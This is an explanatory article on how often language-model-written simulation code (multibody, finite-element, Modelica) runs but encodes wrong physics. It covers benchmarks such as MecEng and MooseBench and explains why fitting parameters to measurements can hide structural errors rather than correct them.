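# How reliable is physical simulation code written by language models, and how far can fitting to measurements correct it?

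## What a simulation model contains, how a language model writes one, and what fitting can change

A physical simulation model is a computer program that calculates how a machine, an industrial plant or a device behaves, such as how fast a motor speeds up under load or how quickly a room cools when the heating fails. Engineers use these models to size equipment and to test operating conditions that would be slow or dangerous to test on the real thing. Building one requires someone who knows both the physics of the device and the simulation software, and such people are scarce. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now do a growing part of this work. An engineer describes the device in ordinary language, and the language model writes the simulation.

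Simulations written by a language model can run without an error message and still describe the wrong physics. Two obvious remedies are to adjust the numbers in the simulation until its output matches measurements of the real device, and to give the language model verified data on materials and components so that it doesn't have to produce them from memory. Neither remedy corrects every kind of mistake, because of how a simulation model is built.

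### Structure and parameters

A mechanistic, or white-box, model takes its equations from physical laws, and its parameters are properties of the real device, such as a mass or the resistance of a coil. A black-box model is a polynomial, neural network or other flexible function fitted to measurements. Many practical models lie between the two. Frochte and Schmidt (2026), in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, describe the advantages of a white-box model, which takes more work to build. Its equations hold beyond the measured range, as far as its structure and parameters are right. An engineer can check each parameter against a data sheet. If the next version of the product has a heavier flywheel, the engineer can change only the inertia, whereas a fitted curve needs new measurements.

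A model's structure is its set of components, equations and connections, and its parameters are the numbers in them. In a model of a mass hanging on a spring, the mass, the spring and the connection between them are part of the structure, and the spring's rate of 8 newtons per metre is a parameter. Fitting changes only the parameters, so it cannot add a damper if the code lacks one.

A model can reproduce every measurement and still have the wrong structure. Frochte and Schmidt give the example of two linked parts that move as one, with friction acting on only one of them. The simulated motion is the same whichever part the model applies the friction to, so no recording of the motion can show which part has friction. The difference matters when someone redesigns one of the parts.

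Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, distinguish physical parameters, which have a meaning in the real system, from tuning parameters, which exist only to make the model work. Fitting can turn a physical parameter into a tuning parameter without changing the code. For example, a heat-loss coefficient becomes a tuning parameter, though its name stays the same, when a fit moves it away from its real value to make up for an error elsewhere.

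### Four forms of generated model

Language models produce mechanistic models in four forms, which differ in how much existing, tested software sits between the generated text and the computed result.

Free code is the least constrained form, typically a Python program written from scratch. *Perceptual Self-Reflection in Agentic Physics Simulation Code Generation* (Shende and Camburn, 2026) describes a system in which language models turn a short request into a complete Python animation of, for example, a travelling wave. Any part of such a program can be wrong, including the equations and their signs, the units, the material constants, and the numerical scheme that carries the equations forward in time. Shende and Camburn use the term "oracle gap" for code that runs cleanly while its physics is wrong, with no reference answer to test it against. To catch such errors, their system passes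 eight frames of the finished animation to a vision model, which judges whether the motion looks right. This check can catch a wave that travels backwards, but it is unlikely to catch a number that is wrong by a factor of two, especially because the system deliberately rescales real parameters to make the motion visible on screen.

When a language model writes an input file for an existing solver, established software supplies the numerical methods, but the language model decides which equations are solved. In MOOSE, an open-source platform for finite-element simulation (which divides a body into small cells and solves the equations on them), each block called a kernel adds one term to an equation. If a kernel is left out, its term is missing from the equation, often without any warning. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows five simulations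 of diffusion in a cavity that all converge, though each departs from the specification in a different place: a boundary condition, a source term, the diffusivity, the treatment of time or the initial state.

Input files can also contain wrong numbers. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026) describes scripts for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms, in which language models used default values where the task required specific ones. Several scripts gave a projectile a velocity of 2000, apparently in metres per second, under a setting that uses ångströms per picosecond. This makes the projectile a hundred times too fast.

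A language model that builds a simulation from library components doesn't write the equations of each part. It chooses the parts, connects them and sets their values. Modelica is an open language for describing physical systems as connected components with equations, and its standard library supplies resistors, gears, heat-storing masses and many other parts. Each connector carries a potential and a flow, such as voltage and current. Joining connectors makes the potentials equal and the flows sum to zero, so nothing is lost at a joint. Frochte and Schmidt, whose agents (language models that can use tools such as a compiler and a simulator) build and calibrate Modelica models, point out some weaknesses. If the agent leaves a parameter unset, the simulation uses a start value and gives at most a warning, and the curve still looks plausible. Conservation can also fail where a computed signal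 drives a source of torque or voltage, because the signal carries no energy balance. Modelica also doesn't require a model to be built from components, so a file can instead hold a flat list of equations or a lookup table.

A declarative list gives the language model the least freedom. *A four-level executable validation protocol for evaluating LLM-generated topology specifications* (Joo, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which the language model writes a structured document that names the equipment of an air-conditioning plant, its connections and its sizes. Fixed software then builds a running model from the document in Simulink, a commercial simulation environment. *Automated generation of experimentally validated digital twins* (Joo, Han and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, reports that an expert who built one such model by hand needed 22 minutes, 47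 parameter entries and about 28 wiring operations, while the software produced it from the list in 88 seconds.

The language model can no longer change the equations of a cooling coil, but it can still make other mistakes. If it writes a supply temperature of 16 °C as 16 K, the text is valid, and only a check on the permitted range, 200 to 500 K, catches the error. If it invents a type of equipment, the model fails when the software looks for that type in its library. A wrong size can pass both checks, and the simulated plant then builds and runs but settles in the wrong state.

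When a language model writes a declarative list instead of free code, its possible errors are in the choice of equipment and the numbers rather than in the equations. This should help calibration, because fitting can adjust a wrong size but can't add a missing term. However, the library must already contain the physics, which an expert has to write and test first.

### Silent errors, verification and validation

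*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors into benign, loud and silent, and illustrates all three with the time step, which is how far a simulation advances in each calculation. Suppose the task calls for a step of 2 femtoseconds. A step of 1 femtosecond is a benign error because it only wastes computing time. A step of 10 is a loud error because it crashes the simulation. A step of 3 is a silent error because the simulation runs to the end and produces data that look reasonable, but the thermodynamics are wrong.

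Chiang and He (2026), in *False Summit and Silent Drift*, document a silent error in the structure of a model. They simulated the growth of graphene in a tube furnace, where methane flows over hot copper. The heat thins the gas about fourfold, so the equation for methane transport has to include the density. Both assistants they used, GPT and Claude, left it out. The simulation converged and showed the methane share dropping to about 27 per cent of its inlet value, which looked just like consumption by the reaction at the surface. Running the simulation with the reaction switched off exposes the error, because the methane share must then stay level in a correct model. Fitting the reaction rate to measurements in the faulty model would have adjusted the rate to compensate for a loss that does not exist.

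Engineers distinguish between verifying a simulation and validating it. Verification checks that the program solves its equations accurately, for instance by halving the time step and seeing whether the answer changes. Validation, as Frochte and Schmidt summarise the standard ASME V&V 10, compares model output with physical experiment at a stated accuracy. Song and colleagues point out that both traditionally assume the input file encodes the right equations. When a language model writes the file, someone has to check that assumption too. Verification cannot check it, because a program can solve the wrong equation accurately, and validation reveals a wrong equation only if the right one would predict a measurably different result for that experiment.

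### Calibration, residuals and identifiability

Wilkinson and Lanyon (2023), in *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models*, define calibration as the estimation of unknown simulator parameters from observational data. Write $y_i$ for the measurements, $u_i$ for the conditions under which someone took them, and $f(u_i,\theta)$ for the output of the model with parameters $\theta$. If the model is right apart from measurement noise $\varepsilon_i$, then $y_i = f(u_i,\theta) + \varepsilon_i$. The most common way to choose the parameters is least squares:

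$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(y_i - f(u_i,\theta)\bigr)^2$$

An optimiser tries values of $\theta$ until the sum stops falling, while $f$ stays fixed. The language model need not take part in this step. In *G-Sim* (2025), for example, it proposes the simulator's structure, and a numerical method then calibrates the parameters.

The differences left over after the fit are the residuals. Measurement noise limits how small they can get, and this limit is called the noise floor. If a thermometer scatters by 0.1 K, even a correct model with correct parameters will differ from the readings by about 0.1 K. Frochte and Schmidt therefore divide the root-mean-square residual by the standard deviation of the noise. A ratio near 1 is the best a correct model can do, and a systematic error as large as the noise raises it to about 1.4. A very flexible model can get below 1 by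 fitting the noise as well. Wilkinson and Lanyon recommend holding back some of the data from the fit to detect this.

A fit that reaches the noise floor can still have the wrong parameters, because several sets of values may fit equally well. A parameter is identifiable if the data determine it. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (Alsammani, 2026) distinguishes structural identifiability, which concerns ideal data that are continuous and free of noise, from practical identifiability, which concerns the finite, noisy data one actually has. A parameter that is structurally identifiable may not be practically identifiable. If even ideal data of a certain kind cannot determine a parameter, more data of that kind will not help. In the tutorial's smallest example, $\dot{x} = -pqx$, only the product $pq$ affects the result, so $p=2$ with $q=3$ gives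 the same curve as $p=1$ with $q=6$.

### A cooling body with the wrong heat capacity

The same thing happens in one of the simplest models in engineering. A warm body stands in a cooler room. Its heat capacity $C$ is 1000 J/K, about that of a kilogram of aluminium, and it loses heat at a rate of $G = 10$ watts for each kelvin by which it is warmer than the room. With $\Delta T$ for that temperature difference and $P$ for the power of a heater inside the body, the heat balance reads

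$$C\,\frac{d\,\Delta T}{dt} = P - G\,\Delta T$$

With the heater off, the temperature difference decays exponentially with a time constant of $C/G = 100$ seconds, so 37 per cent of it remains after 100 seconds.

Suppose a language model writes this program with the right equation but the wrong heat capacity, 2000 J/K. This is a realistic error, since language models sometimes invent material properties. An engineer records a cooling curve and fits $G$ to it. The fit returns 20 W/K, because 2000 divided by 20 is again 100 seconds. The simulated curve now matches the true one exactly, and the residual is only measurement noise. A better thermometer or a hotter start would not reveal the error, because the cooling curve depends on heat capacity and $G$ only through their ratio.

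Then someone switches on a 200 W heater. The body warms until it loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it, which happens at $P/G$ above room temperature. The real body ends up 20 K above the room, and the model predicts 10 K. Both approach their final temperature with the same time constant, so the predicted rise is half the real one at every moment. A designer who relied on this perfectly calibrated model would approve the heater for a body that must stay within 15 K of room temperature.

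The engineer can remove the fault by weighing the body, looking up its specific heat in a reliable table and fixing $C$ at the resulting 1000 J/K. The same cooling curve then yields $G = 10$ W/K. A heater experiment also works, even if nobody suspects the heat capacity. With $C$ left at 2000 J/K, the final rise of 20 K requires $G = 10$ W/K, but this gives a time constant of 200 seconds. After 100 seconds, the model predicts a rise of 7.9 K, while the measured rise is 12.6 K. No value of $G$ matches both the speed of heating and the final temperature, so a systematic residual remains. If the fit can change both parameters, the final temperature determines $G$, the speed determines $C$, and both come out right.

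Real buildings and appliances show the same behaviour. *Unmasking the Role of Remote Sensors in Comfort, Energy and Demand Response* (2024) models the temperature of homes from periods without heating or cooling. For the winter periods it also assumes no other heat gains, and the analysis infers only the time constant, the product of thermal resistance and heat capacity. In *Grey-box Modelling of a Household Refrigeration Unit Using Time Series Data* (2015), one fitted freezer model left residuals with little remaining pattern, which is normally a good sign. But its heat capacity for the chamber air was about a hundred times the value calculated from mass and specific heat, and its heat capacity for the heat exchanger was too small by a similar factor. The total was of the right order of magnitude, so the model may be good enough to predict the temperature of the whole freezer, but the separate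 values are too inaccurate for judging a new heat exchanger.

The desiccant study by Joo and colleagues applies the argument to an industrial plant, whose central part is a rotating wheel that dries air with a material the manufacturer does not disclose. The researchers raised each of six wheel parameters by 20 per cent in the model and recorded how the simulated dew points, a measure of humidity, responded at three fan settings. Four of the parameters had effects in nearly fixed proportion to one another, so ordinary operation determines essentially one number, a product that describes how readily the wheel takes up moisture. How the material releases moisture when heated barely affected the dew points in ordinary operation. Running the plant extremely dry served the same purpose as the heater experiment, because two variants of the release behaviour that ordinary operation could hardly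 separate then differed by 8.5 °C at the wheel outlet.

Joo and colleagues also list the source of every model input. Four values are fitted, each to one stated measurement, and the rest come from the literature, data sheets, plant readings or, in one case, an assumption. They then tested the model on measurements outside the fit. With the wheel bypassed, it gave a chamber dew point of 5.02 °C against a measured 5.10 °C, and its heater power was 4.8 per cent too high. These results are good evidence for the model as a whole but weaker evidence for the individual wheel parameters, because the fitted rotor diameter and the assumed uptake coefficient are factors in the same product.

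### A cooling body with a missing term

In the heat-capacity example the equation was right. Suppose instead that the generated code has only the linear loss term $G\,\Delta T$, while the body really loses $10\,\Delta T + 0.1\,\Delta T^2$ watts because radiation and rising warm air carry off disproportionately more heat as it gets hotter. An engineer measures that holding the body 20 K above the room takes 240 W, and fits $G = 12$ W/K. At 100 K above the room, the model then predicts a loss of 1200 W, but the true loss is 2000 W. Verifying the heat capacity doesn't reduce this error, because heat capacity has no effect at a constant temperature.

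The value of 12 W/K depends on the chosen form of the model and does not correspond to any property of the body. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* (2020) calls such values "pseudo-true". Repeating the measurement at 20 K a hundred times would narrow the error bar around 12, but the error bar would not indicate how far 12 is from the real coefficients.

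Unlike the wrong heat capacity, the missing term can leave traces in the calibration data. If the engineer measures at 5, 10, 15 and 20 K, least squares gives about 11.7 W/K, and the model overstates the loss by 5.8, 6.7 and 2.5 W at the three lower temperatures and understates it by 6.7 W at the highest. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) describes such a smooth pattern as the sign of a discrepancy between the model and the real system. The pattern is clear with a power meter accurate to 1 W, but 10 W of scatter would hide it, and the model would still be wrong by 800 W at 100 K. A second fit under other conditions is a safer test. At 100 K it gives 20 W/K, and a constant coefficient cannot be both 12 and 20 W/K for the same body. Wilkinson and Lanyon describe incompatible estimates of this kind as a consequence of ignoring a fault in the model. The electrophysiology paper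 concludes that validation data should lie far from the calibration data and as close as possible to the intended use, which here means a measurement near 100 K.

Statisticians handle an imperfect model structure by adding a discrepancy function $\delta(u)$ to the model output and estimating it together with the parameters. Li and Xiong cite work by Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014) showing that leaving this term out produces biased and overconfident estimates, and that including it recovers the physical values only when there is real information about the discrepancy. The difficulty is again identifiability, because for any value of $G$, however wrong, some function $\delta$ makes up the difference. Wilkinson and Lanyon's rule of thumb is that a discrepancy term can correct predictions much more easily than parameters. Li and Xiong address the identifiability problem by fixing the average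 discrepancy over chosen regions in advance, at zero if nothing better is known. For mirrors used in chip manufacture, they report accurate predictions at temperatures far above those used for calibration. For the cooling body, an assumed average of zero would mislead, because the missing term is positive at every temperature above that of the room.

The direct fix is to add the missing term to the code. Fitting to two measurements, 240 W at 20 K and 2000 W at 100 K, then gives coefficients of exactly 10 and 0.1. Frochte and Schmidt call this a structural repair, as opposed to a numerical repair, which keeps the equations and changes only how the fit runs. If several parameter values fit equally well, the simulation needs a numerical repair, such as fixing one parameter at a known value. If a systematic residual remains whatever the parameter values, it needs a structural repair, unless it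 was given the wrong input. The engineer or agent has to choose the repair by examining the residuals, because least squares does not make that choice.

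## Mechanical systems: how often generated models fail to run and how often they run wrongly

Whether fitting can correct a generated model depends on which mistakes language models make. In multibody mechanics, researchers can count these mistakes because an expert can write a reference model for every task and software can compare the generated model with it. A multibody system is a set of bodies with joints, springs or contacts between them, such as a pendulum, a robot arm or a car. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called MecEng from 84 multibody modelling tasks and tested 34 language models on it. Thirty-two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, are proprietary. Each language model had one attempt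 per task and could not use error messages to try again.

### From a description to a mechanism

Each task is a text template that software fills with random values, typically five to ten masses, lengths, stiffnesses or similar parameters. The language model first picks the components it needs, such as a rigid body, a hinge or a contact between spheres, from a list. It then receives documentation for those components only and writes a Python program for Exudyn, a multibody simulator. Exudyn supplies the equations of motion and the numerical methods, while the language model specifies the bodies, their positions and masses, and the connections between them.

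Level 1 has 30 tasks with mass points and single rigid bodies on springs or simple joints. Level 2 has 20 tasks with several bodies, rolling wheels, collisions and small vehicles. On level 3 the parts can bend, so the language model also has to produce their geometry. For each of the 22 parts, it writes a program that builds a solid from boxes, cylinders and extruded outlines, divides it into tetrahedra with the mesh generator Netgen, assigns a material and names the surfaces where other parts will attach. A standard reduction method then replaces the unknowns of the mesh with a small number of deformation shapes. For each of the 12 machines, the language model writes a second program that assembles the finished parts.

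The descriptions have to be very exact. The template for a Newton's cradle, the desk toy with a row of swinging balls, gives the mass and radius of all four balls, their numbering, the height of the ceiling and a gap of 2 millimetres between neighbours. If it asked only for "a Newton's cradle with four balls", two correct programs could choose different gaps, the balls would collide at different times, and the comparison would reject a correct model. MecEng therefore measures how well a language model translates a complete specification, and its error rates don't cover how well the language model fills in details that engineers often leave open.

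### Comparing the generated model with the expert's

Software runs the expert's program with the same random values and copies its solver settings into the generated program. It then compares the coordinates $q_i$ of all bodies at all time steps $t_k$:

$$\sqrt{\sum_{k}\sum_{i}\bigl(q_i^{\text{generated}}(t_k)-q_i^{\text{expert}}(t_k)\bigr)^2}\;\le\;10^{-5}$$

The limit is strict but allows for rounding. Adding the springs in a different order changes the last digits of a calculation, and these differences can grow as the simulation runs.

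Different models can produce the same motion, so the benchmark also turns each model into a graph, with components as nodes and the references between them as edges. One check tests whether the two graphs have the same types of component in the same arrangement, ignoring parameter values. Another compares those values, such as masses, stiffnesses and joint positions. The task must still have a unique answer, because a spring and a damper can be modelled as one component or two, which gives different graphs for the same physics.

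For flexible parts, the material values must match exactly and the mass must be within 1 per cent. The software also measures the distance between the two meshes and compares the first three natural frequencies, with a tolerance of 5 per cent. The frequencies depend on shape, stiffness and the position of the attachment surfaces.

### How many models ran, and how many were right

Gerstmayr and colleagues report only combined results for levels 1 and 2, where each language model wrote 1,000 programs, 20 for each of the 50 templates. For the eight best open-weight models, the program crashed or the simulation did not finish in an average of 9.9 per cent of tasks. A further 17.1 per cent ran to the end but failed a check. The paper describes these as hard-to-detect physical or kinematic errors.

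Their published rates allow a finer division, in per cent of tasks:

| Language models | Did not run | Ran, wrong motion | Ran, right motion, failed another check | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 open-weight | 31.7 | 24.2 | 7.0 | 37.1 |
| Eight best open-weight | 9.9 | 12.6 | 4.5 | 73.0 |
| qwen3.6:27b (best open-weight) | 6.0 | 10.7 | 1.2 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.1 | 7.4 | 5.5 | 86.0 |
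| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 91.4 |

The 17.1 per cent therefore slightly overstates the rate of physical errors. The motion was wrong in 12.6 per cent of tasks. In the other 4.5 per cent, the motion matched the expert's, but the language model had left a required component off its initial list or some number in the graph differed. Such a difference may be harmless, or it may be a real error that this motion doesn't reveal. For instance, a wrong mass doesn't change the path of a freely falling mass point.

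Code from better models crashes less often, but a larger share of its remaining failures are silent, meaning that the simulation runs to the end and is wrong. About half of the failures were silent across all the open-weight models, compared with 97 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. Input files for finite-element solvers can also run and still be wrong. A repair loop can help with a crash by returning the error message to the model, but finding a silent error takes a separate test. In *Creation, Evaluation and Self-Validation of Simulation Models with Large Language Models* (Möltner, Manzl and colleagues, 2026), language models applied a predefined set of validation methods to generated simulations, and most of the models identified a majority of the incorrect ones. The tasks came from an earlier and easier set, which the best current models solve almost completely.

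Most errors are in the numerical values. For the eight best open-weight models, the types and arrangement of components matched in 88.6 per cent of tasks, nearly as many as produced code that ran, but both these and the numerical values matched in only 76.0 per cent. Across five of these models with reasoning switched off, the most common errors were attachment points in the wrong place (42 per 1,000 tasks), wrong mass or inertia (41) and wrong joint and spring settings (40). Loads and gravity were almost always right.

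### Wrong models that the solver accepts

One of the level 3 machines is a flexible table that carries a load. The table's origin is in the middle of its plate, so the program has to raise the table by the height of the feet plus half the thickness of the plate to stand it on the floor. Many language models raised it by the height of the feet alone. With feet 70 cm high and a plate 4 cm thick, the feet would extend 2 cm below the floor. If the program fixes the feet to the ground wherever they are, the table bends under its load as it should, but 2 cm too low. The solver calculates forces and motion for the positions in the program, and its equations also hold at the lower position.

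Gerstmayr and colleagues found that even the strongest models had similar trouble choosing which edges to bevel. Claude Opus 4.8 never produced a correct "bearing block with pedestal", and gemma4:31b, the best open-weight model on level 3, never produced a correct mounting bracket. Both parts need a bevel on particular edges. A block with a bevel on the wrong edge is still a closed solid, so Netgen can mesh it. If the wrong edge is as long as the right one, the mass is also correct, and only the comparison of shapes or frequencies can expose the error.

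*ChronoLLM* (Wang, Negrut and colleagues, 2025) includes a script with a wrong hinge axis, written by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, when asked for a double pendulum in the simulator PyChrono. The script could not run because it called functions that do not exist, and correcting those calls would have left a silent error. The pendulum should swing in the x-y plane, which requires hinges about the z axis, but the script's hinges turn about the y axis. If gravity acts along y, the pendulum is hinged like a door, so its weight exerts no turning force about the hinges and it stays sticking out sideways. This is a valid mechanism, so it would not cause the solver to stop.

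Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini (trained it further) on PyChrono examples and repeated the request. The new script ran without an error, but it gives the first arm an odd moment of inertia. It draws the arm as a cylinder 2 metres long with a radius of 0.2 metres, and sets its mass to 1 kilogram and its moment of inertia about the axes across its length to 1 kg m². A uniform cylinder of that size and mass has 0.34 kg m², so the simulated arm swings more slowly than a uniform one would. The request gave no dimensions, so there is no correct value to compare with. MecEng describes its systems exactly to avoid this problem.

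Fitting would compensate for a wrong inertia much as it would for the wrong heat capacity of the cooling body. Suppose a disc turns on a torsion spring, and the program calculates its inertia as if it were a solid sphere of the same mass and radius. The inertia is then $\tfrac{2}{5}mr^2$ instead of $\tfrac{1}{2}mr^2$, which is 20 per cent too low. The frequency of the oscillation depends only on stiffness divided by inertia, so a fit to a recorded oscillation lowers the stiffness by 20 per cent and reproduces the frequency exactly. Under a constant torque, the fitted model then twists 25 per cent too far. Hinge axes and joint positions are also numbers in the program, but an engineer would rarely fit them because checking them against a drawing is simpler.

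### Fine-tuning, size, release date and reasoning

In ChronoLLM, an earlier approach, Wang and colleagues trained language models to write code for one particular simulator. They used the benchmark *SimBench* (2024), which reports that the strongest model without special training passed only 13 per cent of its tasks at the first attempt. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 41.8 to 68.0, but Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters gained only two points. Another language model acted as the judge and was given the reference code and the documentation. When the judge had only the documentation, fine-tuning lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 43.2 to 38.0. Some of the large gain may therefore reflect resemblance to the reference scripts, and none of these scores is based on a comparison of simulated motion. Wang and colleagues call the scripts rarely perfect, though often useful as a starting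 point.

The models in MecEng had no special training and received only short documentation in the prompt. Under these conditions, newer general models do far better than old ones. The early qwen:72b, with 72 billion parameters, passed 1.4 per cent of the tasks on levels 1 and 2, while the newer qwen3.5:4b, with about 4 billion, passed 33.8 per cent. Gerstmayr and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are six to twelve months behind proprietary ones.

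Larger models do much better within some families: Llama 3.1 passed 3.7 per cent with 8 billion parameters and 47.3 per cent with 70 billion. But qwen3.5:27b reached 81.1 per cent and the larger qwen3.5:122b only 62.5 per cent, partly because it left a required component off its list in 13.4 per cent of tasks.

Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, had mixed effects. It raised gemma4:31b from 81.1 to 86.0 per cent, level with GPT-5.2 at its default settings, and gpt-oss:20b from 67.6 to 76.0. Both Qwen models in this test got worse by more than four points. Averaged over five models, errors in attachment points, body placement and inertia fell by factors of three to five, which suggests that reasoning helps with geometry. Errors in initial velocity, mostly of rolling wheels, fell by only about a fifth. The runs with reasoning also used a higher temperature,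 a setting that makes the output more random, so these changes may not be due to reasoning alone. Reasoning also greatly increased the amount of generated text, which grew 21-fold for qwen3.5:27b.

Flexible machines remain much harder than rigid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 65.4 per cent of them, GPT-5.2 59.6 per cent and gemma4:31b 52.1 per cent, while the six open-weight models averaged 24.6 per cent. Most failures occur when the models build the parts. The six open-weight models built only 50.7 per cent of the parts correctly, and a machine can need up to three. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly assembled 92 per cent of the machines whose parts had passed.

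### Errors in the expert models

All of these rates are accurate only if the expert's model is right. Gerstmayr and colleagues could not read all 94,565 files from their tests, but they inspected the tasks that the proprietary models failed. Some of these failures were due to errors in the task description or the expert's program. They report that inspecting the best proprietary model's failures revealed about as many human errors as the model itself made on levels 1 and 2. They corrected the tasks and reference programs over several rounds.

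Taken at face value, this means that when the best model and the expert disagreed, the expert was wrong about as often as the model. A mismatch shows that at least one of the two models is wrong or that the description is ambiguous. The search could find human errors only where a strong language model gave a different answer, so a mistake that both made would still count as a success. A few remaining errors in the reference programs would change little for the eight open-weight models, whose failure rate averaged 27 per cent, but they could matter for Claude Opus 4.8, which failed 8.6 per cent of the tasks. The study did not give people the same tasks under the same conditions, so it is unclear how an engineer would compare.

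Gerstmayr and colleagues suggest comparing several independently generated models, possibly written for different simulators. That would reduce dependence on one expert, provided the language models don't make the same mistakes.

### Checking the physics without a reference trajectory

*PhysCodeBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests short scenes, such as a bouncing ball or a collapsing tower, by reading positions and velocities directly from the simulator at every step. For 200 test scenes, experts wrote 436 assertions from the description alone, for example that a ball's first rebound from a trampoline must reach between 60 and 95 per cent of its starting height. Where a scene has a physical invariant, the software checks that too, for example whether momentum stays constant to within 5 per cent in a collision. Because there is no single correct trajectory, different programs can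 pass, and the descriptions need not be as exact as those in MecEng.

The best general model in the test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, passed 23.8 per cent of the assertions, counting every assertion about a crashed program as failed. On the scenes that ran and had a suitable invariant, it passed an average of 35.3 per cent of the physical checks. The models tested are much older than the best in MecEng, and the tasks differ, so the two sets of rates are hardly comparable. Xie and colleagues also trained a group of specialised models on 1,000 other scenes, which raised the share of assertions passed to 70.6 per cent. The model that corrects errors in this group runs only after a crash, so it does not correct programs that run with the wrong physics.

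The experts' work was imperfect here too. Their reference programs passed 98.6 per cent of the assertions and failed about six, although a second expert had reviewed each one.

Conservation checks catch some errors that are easy to miss in the code's output. In one program, a ball had a coefficient of restitution of 1.4, so it left the ground 1.4 times as fast as it arrived and gained height with every bounce. An energy check detects this without a reference model. The same check would miss the error in the pendulum arm with three times the inertia of its cylinder, because a frictionless pendulum conserves energy whatever its inertia.

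## Finite-element input files: recovering the equations that the generated code solves

In the MecEng benchmark, the simulator supplied the equations of motion, and most of the errors were in the numbers. When a language model writes an input file for MOOSE, however, its choice of kernels determines which terms the equations contain. Fitting cannot restore a missing term, but software can detect the omission without running the simulation, because a given kernel always represents the same term. Song and colleagues use this correspondence to recover the equations from a generated file and compare them with the intended ones.

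### From the input file back to the equations

The MooseBench benchmark has 220 tasks. Almost half concern heat conduction, and the rest cover elasticity, plasticity, flow through porous ground and phase-field models, which simulate how regions of a material grow and change shape. Each prompt gives the geometry, material values, boundary and initial conditions and time steps in ordinary engineering language, without using MOOSE-specific names. An expert wrote a reference input file for every prompt.

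The software reads an input file in four steps:

1. It takes the time scheme, steady or transient, from the block that controls the solver.
2. It looks up each kernel in a table of mathematical terms. "HeatConduction", for example, becomes a diffusion term that acts on the temperature, with the conductivity as its coefficient. Kernels with different names but the same mathematics get the same label.
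3. It notes the type, location and value of each boundary condition, and the type and value of each initial condition.
4. It collects the material properties that the file states.

Song and colleagues call the resulting list a physics contract. The software extracts one from the expert's file in the same way and compares the two item by item, without using a language model as a judge. The temperature may be named "T" in one file and "temp" in the other, so the software matches variables by the terms that act on them. The table covers 762 of the 766 kernel terms in the expert files. The software lists unknown kernels separately, and they don't affect the score.

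The method needs simulation software in which each block has a fixed mathematical meaning. Small trials with four other packages, including FEniCS and FreeFEM, also gave good results. However, OpenFOAM, a widely used program for fluid flow, doesn't expose its equations in this form.

Each item in the reference contract becomes a check $j$ with a weight $w_j$. The intent fidelity score (IFS) is the weighted share of checks that the generated file passes:

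$$\text{IFS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{j\ \text{failed}} w_j}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

The penalty is 4 points for a missing time derivative, 3 for a wrong main term such as conduction, 2 for a missing coupling between variables or a wrong type of boundary condition, 1 for a wrong value, and 0.7 for a missing source. Coefficients count as equal if they differ by at most 10 per cent. An expert set these penalties, and Song and colleagues describe them as engineering choices.

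### A lost time derivative and a lost heat source

One of their examples is a steel rod that warms up over time. With density $\rho$, specific heat $c_p$ and conductivity $k$, the temperature $T$ obeys

$$\nabla\cdot(k\,\nabla T) = \rho\,c_p\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial t}$$

The language model wrote the conduction kernel but left out the time-derivative kernel, so the file solves $\nabla^2 T = 0$. MOOSE runs it without an error. The simulated rod reaches its final temperatures in the first time step, whereas a real steel rod 10 centimetres long would take several minutes.

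Fitting can't help here because changing the conductivity $k$ doesn't change the simulated temperatures. If both ends of the rod have fixed temperatures, the steady solution is a straight line between them for any $k$.

Suppose the contract contains only the two terms and the two end temperatures. The weights are then 4, 3, 2 and 2, so the file without the time derivative loses 4 of 11 points and scores 0.64.

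In another of their examples, the language model left out the heat source inside a body. For a steady problem with two boundary conditions, the same simplified count gives a weight of 3 to conduction, 0.7 to the source and 2 to each boundary condition. The file without the source loses 0.7 of 7.7 points and scores 0.91. Song and colleagues treat a file as faithful if it scores at least 0.85, so a file that omits the heat source could pass.

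### Direct generation, a written specification and feedback on the equations

Song and colleagues compared three ways of producing the files. In direct generation, the language model turns the prompt straight into an input file. In the version with a specification, it first writes out a physics contract from the prompt and then uses this as a checklist. In the version with refinement, software also reads the equations back out of the file and reports every difference from that contract, such as a missing term or a wrong type of boundary. The language model gets up to two rounds of corrections, and the system keeps a correction only if it raises the score. The mean scores against the experts' contracts were:

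| Language model | Direct | With specification | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.744 | 0.800 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.756 | 0.769 | 0.802 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.599 | 0.668 | 0.782 |

GPT-5.4's gain from the specification alone is small enough to be due to chance. Refinement helped all three models, DeepSeek the most. When all structural checks are weighted equally, the gains from refinement shrink to 0.058 for Sonnet, 0.021 for GPT-5.4 and 0.107 for DeepSeek.

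The paper emphasises the hard cases, where direct generation scored below 0.7. Sonnet had 84 of these, and refinement raised their scores by an average of 0.27. Together with the overall gain, this implies that scores on Sonnet's other 136 cases fell by about 0.05 on average. Some of this pattern would appear with any second attempt, because cases that scored badly the first time tend to improve and cases that scored well tend to get worse. Even so, it is doubtful that refinement helps a file that is already good.

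The scores for each type of check matter more for calibration. Refinement raised Sonnet's score for the terms of the equations from 0.75 to 0.91, but lowered its score for coefficients from 0.74 to 0.49. Coefficient scores also fell for the other two models. Part of the drop may come from the software that reads the input files, which in one documented case read a diffusivity as text and could not match it with a number. Even if the drop is real, refinement may still be worthwhile for an engineer who can fit the coefficients to measurements.

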